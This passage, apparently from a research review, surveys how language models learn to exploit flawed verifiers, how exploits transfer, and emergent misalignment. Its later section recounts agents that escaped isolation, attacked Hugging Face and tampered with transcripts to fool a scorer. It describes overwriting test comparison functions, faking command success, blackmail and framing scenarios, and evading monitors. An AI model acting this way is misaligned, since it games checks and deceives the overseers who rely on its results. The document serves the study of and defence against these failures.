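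Separation removed more than half of the successful attacks by a model that couldn't see the verifier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same precaution in actual training on software repositories. The training setup also removed later changes from the repository's history so that the policy couldn't find the reference fix. An AI judge inspected passing submissions, and successful exploits received no reward.

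Later rounds helped less, but repeated repair worked better than a single repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and patched the verifier once, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, 83.3% of attacks with the code visible still succeeded. In one task, the tests used a comparison function from a software library, and the attacker replaced it with one that did nothing. The fixer then wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker found a way to overwrite that too. Attacks collected before the first repair could not have included the second one, because the function it overwrote did not exist yet.

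Shared flaws were easier to eliminate than scattered ones. After repair, Opus 5 never succeeded in exploiting 53 KernelBench tasks without seeing the verifier, but it still succeeded in 35.1% of attempts on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. We would expect this if one set of patches can protect every task on a shared harness. However, a different model repaired the KernelBench tasks. Opus 5 also still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts on them when it could see the verifier's code.

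A patch can also block honest solutions or leave the exploit working. Zhong and colleagues validated their KernelBench patches with only the reference solution, and the final verifier blocked every test attack but also rejected every honest attempt. With two of the defences relaxed, it again accepted 98% of one model's honest attempts and still blocked the attacks. In Rajan's study, an AI judge reported seven exploitable programming tasks as repaired, but running the exploits against the new tests showed that only one was.

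Some flaws can't be fixed by patching the verifier. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container the visible result is the same as if the agent had only deleted it.

How these results apply to training is uncertain. The attackers had instructions to cheat, which most policies in training do not, so the rates in the table overstate how often a policy would find the remaining flaws by itself. But a run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step includes 51,200 attempts, and the update can reinforce a single success. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future work.

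### How to test whether an exploit is local

The most direct test is to fix the flaw, keep the task and measure what remains. In the prime-counting task, suppose a trained policy writes 100 programs: 60 lookup tables, 10 that count up to and including n, 25 correct ones and 5 that crash. The original tests pass 95 of them. Adding a hidden test with n = 50 rejects the lookup tables but not the 10 programs that include n, because 50 is not prime and both ways of counting give 15. The repaired tests therefore pass 35 programs, of which 25 are correct.

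The policy's reward has dropped by 60 points, all of which depended on the lookup table. The remaining 10 undeserved points come from a different flaw. More generally, as long as neither evaluator rejects correct work:

reward that depended on the closed flaw = original pass rate − repaired pass rate

reward that depends on other flaws = repaired pass rate − true pass rate

The test has to be hidden because, if the prompt showed it, the policy could add a fourth entry to its table. The repair would then rule out the three-entry program but still allow the same method.

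A full experiment would take four steps:

1. Train a policy until the exploit is common, and save its responses.
2. Repair the evaluator without changing the tasks, prompts or tools, then run known exploits and known correct solutions through it to confirm that the repair works.
3. Score the saved responses with both evaluators and, if possible, with an exact check.
4. Continue training one copy with the repaired evaluator and another with the original, and see whether the exploit fades and whether a new one replaces it.

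The second step is harder than it sounds. In Zhang's comparison, the larger test set replaced the original tests instead of adding to them. The two sets had no test in common for 313 of 378 problems, so the replacement could have opened new gaps while closing old ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends comparing a permissive checker with a stricter version before training and inspecting the responses on which they disagree. This would reveal such problems early.

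*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* already has most of what the third step needs. It trains policies against different faulty verifiers on one task and has an exact verifier to score every response. Scoring each policy with the other policies' verifiers would directly measure how well its exploit transfers to them.

Beigi and colleagues came closest to the fourth step when they switched a model to complete tests. Most of the exploitation stopped, but when the faulty tests returned, it came back much faster than it had first developed. Fixing the tests had stopped the exploits from earning reward without removing everything the model had learned from them.

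## When the learned behaviour carries over to other environments

In a new environment, a policy that has learned an exploit might look for another flaw, or it might simply do the task. The outcome depends on what the training strengthened.

### A specific trick or a general step

Training may strengthen only a specific response to specific prompts. A policy that has learned to write lookup tables would then write one whenever a prompt shows tests with expected values, and otherwise behave as before. But the update reinforces the whole rollout, including any reasoning before the program. If that reasoning usually starts by working out what the tests check, training strengthens this step too. Working out what is checked is useful wherever an evaluator has a flaw, even if lookup tables fail there.

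A variety of exploits should favour general reasoning about the evaluator. Suppose a training step has 260 rollouts and 1% of them are successful exploits, or 2.6 on average. If one exploit works on every problem, it is rewarded all 2.6 times, and the policy doesn't need to think about the evaluator. If the problems instead require 26 equally common kinds of exploit, each kind is rewarded only 0.1 times per step, while a line of reasoning that leads to all of them is still rewarded 2.6 times. Golechha and colleagues have a similar intuition. They argue that the simplest solution is to memorise the exploits when there are few, and to learn to seek reward in general when there are many.

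This argument only works if the policy already reasons about the evaluator before exploiting it. The word searches on GPT-OSS-20b suggest that early exploits mostly follow ordinary reasoning, so at first there would be no reasoning about the evaluator to reinforce.

### New exploits after training on old ones

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) was an early test. Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery. In a small share of episodes, the trained models then rewrote their own reward function, although no earlier environment had rewarded that.

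Three later experiments measured how often models used exploits that training did not reward. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on half of djinn's 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other half. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a similar test with 8,993 written scenarios, whose exploits range from harmless to very harmful. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning against a learned reward model in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, which is separate from their work on three loopholes. They tested for programming exploits, such as hardcoded outputs, and for sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

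| Experiment | Model | Training | Test | Exploit rate on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-OSS-20b | 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit | 13 other kinds | about 25% |
| EleutherAI | Qwen3-32B | The same examples | The same 13 kinds | under 5% |
| *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* | GPT-4.1 | Examples of exploits that do minor harm | Exploits that do serious harm | 28% before, 78% after |
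| *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* | GPT-4.1 | Examples without oversight | Exploits that must evade oversight | 23% before, 50% after |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 or 8 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on programming exploits | Sycophancy | 36.2% before, 58.7% after |
| Beigi and colleagues | 7 or 8 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on sycophancy | Programming exploits | 4.2% before, 28.3% after |

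In EleutherAI's experiment, both models found about 35% of the unseen exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited the verifiers in about a quarter of cases, while Qwen3-32B mostly stopped. Fine-tuning generally made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, so it seems to have changed their inclinations more than their abilities. But every prompt included a hint, and all 26 kinds of flaw came from one library of programming problems, so the experiment measures transfer between flaws but not between kinds of work.

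The scenarios in *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* cover a much wider range of work. In one, an AI system flies a drone through a burnt warehouse and earns a point for each hot spot in its images. It can raise its score by lighting new fires with a welding torch and then deleting the torch from the flight log. The prompt forbids this but also explains exactly how the scoring program works, so the model doesn't have to investigate anything. The rise from 28% to 78% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 became more willing to use a loophole at other people's expense, but little evidence about whether it would look for one.

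It is also hard to tell from this experiment whether the model was pursuing reward or just behaving badly. The dataset includes versions in which no exploit earns a reward, which should distinguish the two. But human reviewers found that only 64% of these versions worked as intended, compared with 88% of the exploitable ones.

Hardcoding an output has little in common with agreeing with a mistaken user, so a shared trick can't easily explain the transfer between programming and sycophancy. But exploitation may not have caused the transfer. Beigi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning, not with one trained on programming tasks it couldn't exploit, so some of the extra sycophancy might come from training against a reward model in general. They also rewarded the policy for escaping a detector, which ordinary training doesn't do.

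Yudelson and Ivanov's study is more relevant here because their models learned exploits through reinforcement alone. After training, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b attempted exploits much more often on held-out tests, and succeeded more often. The tests included a chess environment and programming tasks with impossible requirements. Khalifa and colleagues likewise report that reinforcement learning spread exploitation beyond the number game where it began.

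In Yudelson and Ivanov's tests, though, the gains were large where the environment resembled the training ones or the scoring was obvious, and small elsewhere. In a maze environment, the model rarely searched the file system for the file containing the reward function, but the few times it did, it exploited the function successfully. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even if it hadn't worked.

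In another test, the model could take more than its share of processors to speed up a calculation. A trained model mostly worked out long calculations in advance instead, then reused the results while the timer ran. Yudelson and Ivanov had not expected this exploit in that environment, but their models had found a very similar one during training.

They conclude that the models learned a toolkit of specific strategies and a slight drive to use them. This conclusion falls between the two accounts. A toolkit can be used in more environments than one response to one kind of prompt, but a policy that generally studied the evaluator would have searched the maze's files more often. The result may also depend on the training, since a slight penalty for long responses could have discouraged searching and nearly all the training environments involved software engineering.

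### Misbehaviour that earns no reward

A policy that exploits many evaluators might still behave well when there is no score to raise. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) first described it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved.

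Learning to exploit evaluators can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant exploits its evaluator. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models went on to exploit more realistic tasks, but only some also misbehaved in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong and consistent effects using reinforcement learning in Anthropic's coding environments. Their models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research, and reasoned about harmful goals while appearing to accept their training.

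Two groups have since repeated that experiment with open-weight models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed, and described the exploits in the prompt. They then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. One measure comes from a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In another, the model assists with trading and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

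Misbehaviour rose clearly as the models learned to exploit the tests, but not in runs where they never learned to do so. Models trained on a version without the loopholes also scored lower on misbehaviour, which rules out reinforcement learning on programming problems as a sufficient cause.

Golechha and colleagues found much less consistent effects. They used the same three exploits as MacDiarmid and colleagues and tested models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The table covers some of the runs that misbehaved most. The average also includes tests on which the models hardly misbehaved at all:

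| Model | Source of its knowledge of the exploits | Disrupts the monitor | Frames the colleague | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Prompt | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Synthetic documents | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Synthetic documents | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Synthetic documents | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
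| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Synthetic documents | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the misbehaviour came from these two scenarios, so the average doesn't show how serious or how narrow it was. Some of it may also have another cause, because in the runs with documents, the 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when the environment had no loopholes. This makes that model's overall increase less certain. The increase for the larger Olmo model was significant.

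Yudelson and Ivanov ran all six misbehaviour tests from the Anthropic study and got scores of about zero. The only exception was Kimi K2.5, which sometimes disrupted the monitor both before and after training.

### Why the results disagree

Researchers have varied some of the candidate causes one at a time, mainly the wording of the training prompt, whether they added documents that describe exploits approvingly, and the choice of model. For the other causes, we have to compare experiments that differ in many ways at once.

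One possible factor is whether the model learned from demonstrations or through reinforcement. Imitating text that a model might never have written could change its character more than rewarding its own responses does. Both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after learning exploits through reinforcement. The training content differed as well as the method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

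Demonstrations aren't necessary for wider misbehaviour, because both MacDiarmid and colleagues and Jose and Stastny got it from reinforcement learning. Demonstrations also don't guarantee a larger effect. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, its average misbehaviour rose by about 4 percentage points, similar to the rise they saw after reinforcement learning.

#### Documents and prompts

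Documents about exploits might teach a model to see exploitation as a single trait associated with other kinds of misbehaviour. Learning to exploit tests could then lead the model to misbehave in those other ways too. Yudelson and Ivanov, who used no such documents, suggest this as one reason for their result. But wider misbehaviour also appeared in experiments where only the prompt described the exploits, so the documents can't be necessary.

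In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b misbehave more, even before reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny tried to use documents to reduce misbehaviour. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic texts that presented exploitation as a way of helping developers find and fix faults. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to exploit the tests, its misbehaviour scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents (p = 0.008).

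Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between exploits and bad behaviour, despite their favourable message. A second experiment fits this explanation. They wrote documents linking exploitation to consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences determine whether it is right. The untrained model did not strongly associate the two. After training on these documents and then learning the exploits, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often, an effect that neither kind of training had alone. Documents can therefore affect what carries over, at least when they don't have to overturn an existing association.

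The experiments on open-weight models don't test the effect of documents that describe exploits as misaligned. Testing this would require training models on equal amounts of text that condemns exploits, approves of them, or merely describes them, then giving each model the same reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny tested the wording of the training prompt more directly. In some runs, they added a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned the exploits, but it then misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned them. Runs with and without the statement used the same programming problems and starting model, so learning an exploit wasn't enough on its own to cause wider misbehaviour. That misbehaviour seems to depend partly on whether the model treats the exploit as a violation.

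MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting worked, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit in Olmo 7B. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling the model from partway through training that exploitation was a sign of a broken, misaligned system. Exploitation dropped briefly and then returned, without any wider misbehaviour. The habit was already well established when they introduced the prompt, so prompts like this might have more effect if used from the start of training.

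#### Variety and the choice of model

The effect of variety in training is the least settled. Golechha and colleagues expect more kinds of exploit to produce more misbehaviour, because a general habit of seeking reward would be more closely tied to the rest of the model's character. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments and saw less misbehaviour. They wonder whether a few easily memorised exploits make it easier for a model to learn a single identity as a cheater, but admit that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

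It is also hard to keep the exploits varied. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that its tests would require different exploits, but GPT-OSS-120b eventually replaced the program that runs commands with one that always reports success, which let it pass every test with a single exploit. An experiment designed with many flaws could therefore still reward only one exploit. A proper test would train copies of the same model on few or many kinds of exploit and check which kinds each copy used.

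The choice of model has a large effect on whether exploitation transfers. EleutherAI's two models learned from the same examples, but their results differed greatly. The choice may also affect wider misbehaviour. When the prompt described the exploits, Golechha and colleagues found that such misbehaviour increased in most of their models but very little in GPT-OSS-120b. We can't attribute these differences to model family alone, because the models also differ in size and earlier training. OpenAI had already finished post-training the GPT-OSS models, whereas Golechha and colleagues began with less fully trained versions of Olmo.

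GPT-OSS models readily used new exploits in some experiments and showed little wider misbehaviour in others. These results suggest that a model can carry exploitation over to new environments without misbehaving more widely. A developer who tests a model's general conduct and finds nothing wrong therefore shouldn't conclude that it won't exploit the next flawed evaluator.

### Frontier agents and an evaluator they couldn't see

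The most detailed evidence about the most capable systems comes from their behaviour after training. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark and related experiments. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and capture a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

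Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents could already produce answers because they had worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its flags. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag.

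The agents put much of their effort into defeating that check. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones and to tamper with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another, though only in small trials. OpenAI's set-up didn't run the check, according to the full report from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models and employs two of the three investigators.

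The OpenAI agents' behaviour looks much more like a general habit of reasoning about the evaluator than a memorised trick. They inferred how the scorer worked from the benchmark's published paper, and many acted for days on a mistaken inference. Yudelson and Ivanov's models, by contrast, rarely searched for a reward function they could have found. If developers trained a policy as persistent as the OpenAI agents against a flawed evaluator, it would probably sample an exploit soon.

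But it can't show that exploits rewarded in training caused the behaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI withheld some details about how it trained the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The evaluation also encouraged exploitation. The task was to attack software, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as instructed, and agents pressured each other to join in. Because OpenAI chose the transcripts mainly by searching for agents that had used the message board, the investigators can't say how common this reasoning was among all the agents.

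Two observations hint at a connection with training, though neither establishes that an exploit had earned reward. OpenAI has reported that agents used unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards. The agents in the incident also worried that the scorer would read their commands, but not their reasoning. METR suggests that they might have learned this from reinforcement learning, since OpenAI tries not to train on a model's reasoning, but they might equally have known how such scorers usually work.

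To trace the behaviour further, investigators would need access to the training itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and count them. METR also recommends experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. To study exploits this way, investigators could train one copy of a model with the exploitable environments and another with repaired versions, then give both the same impossible tasks with a scorer that neither has seen.
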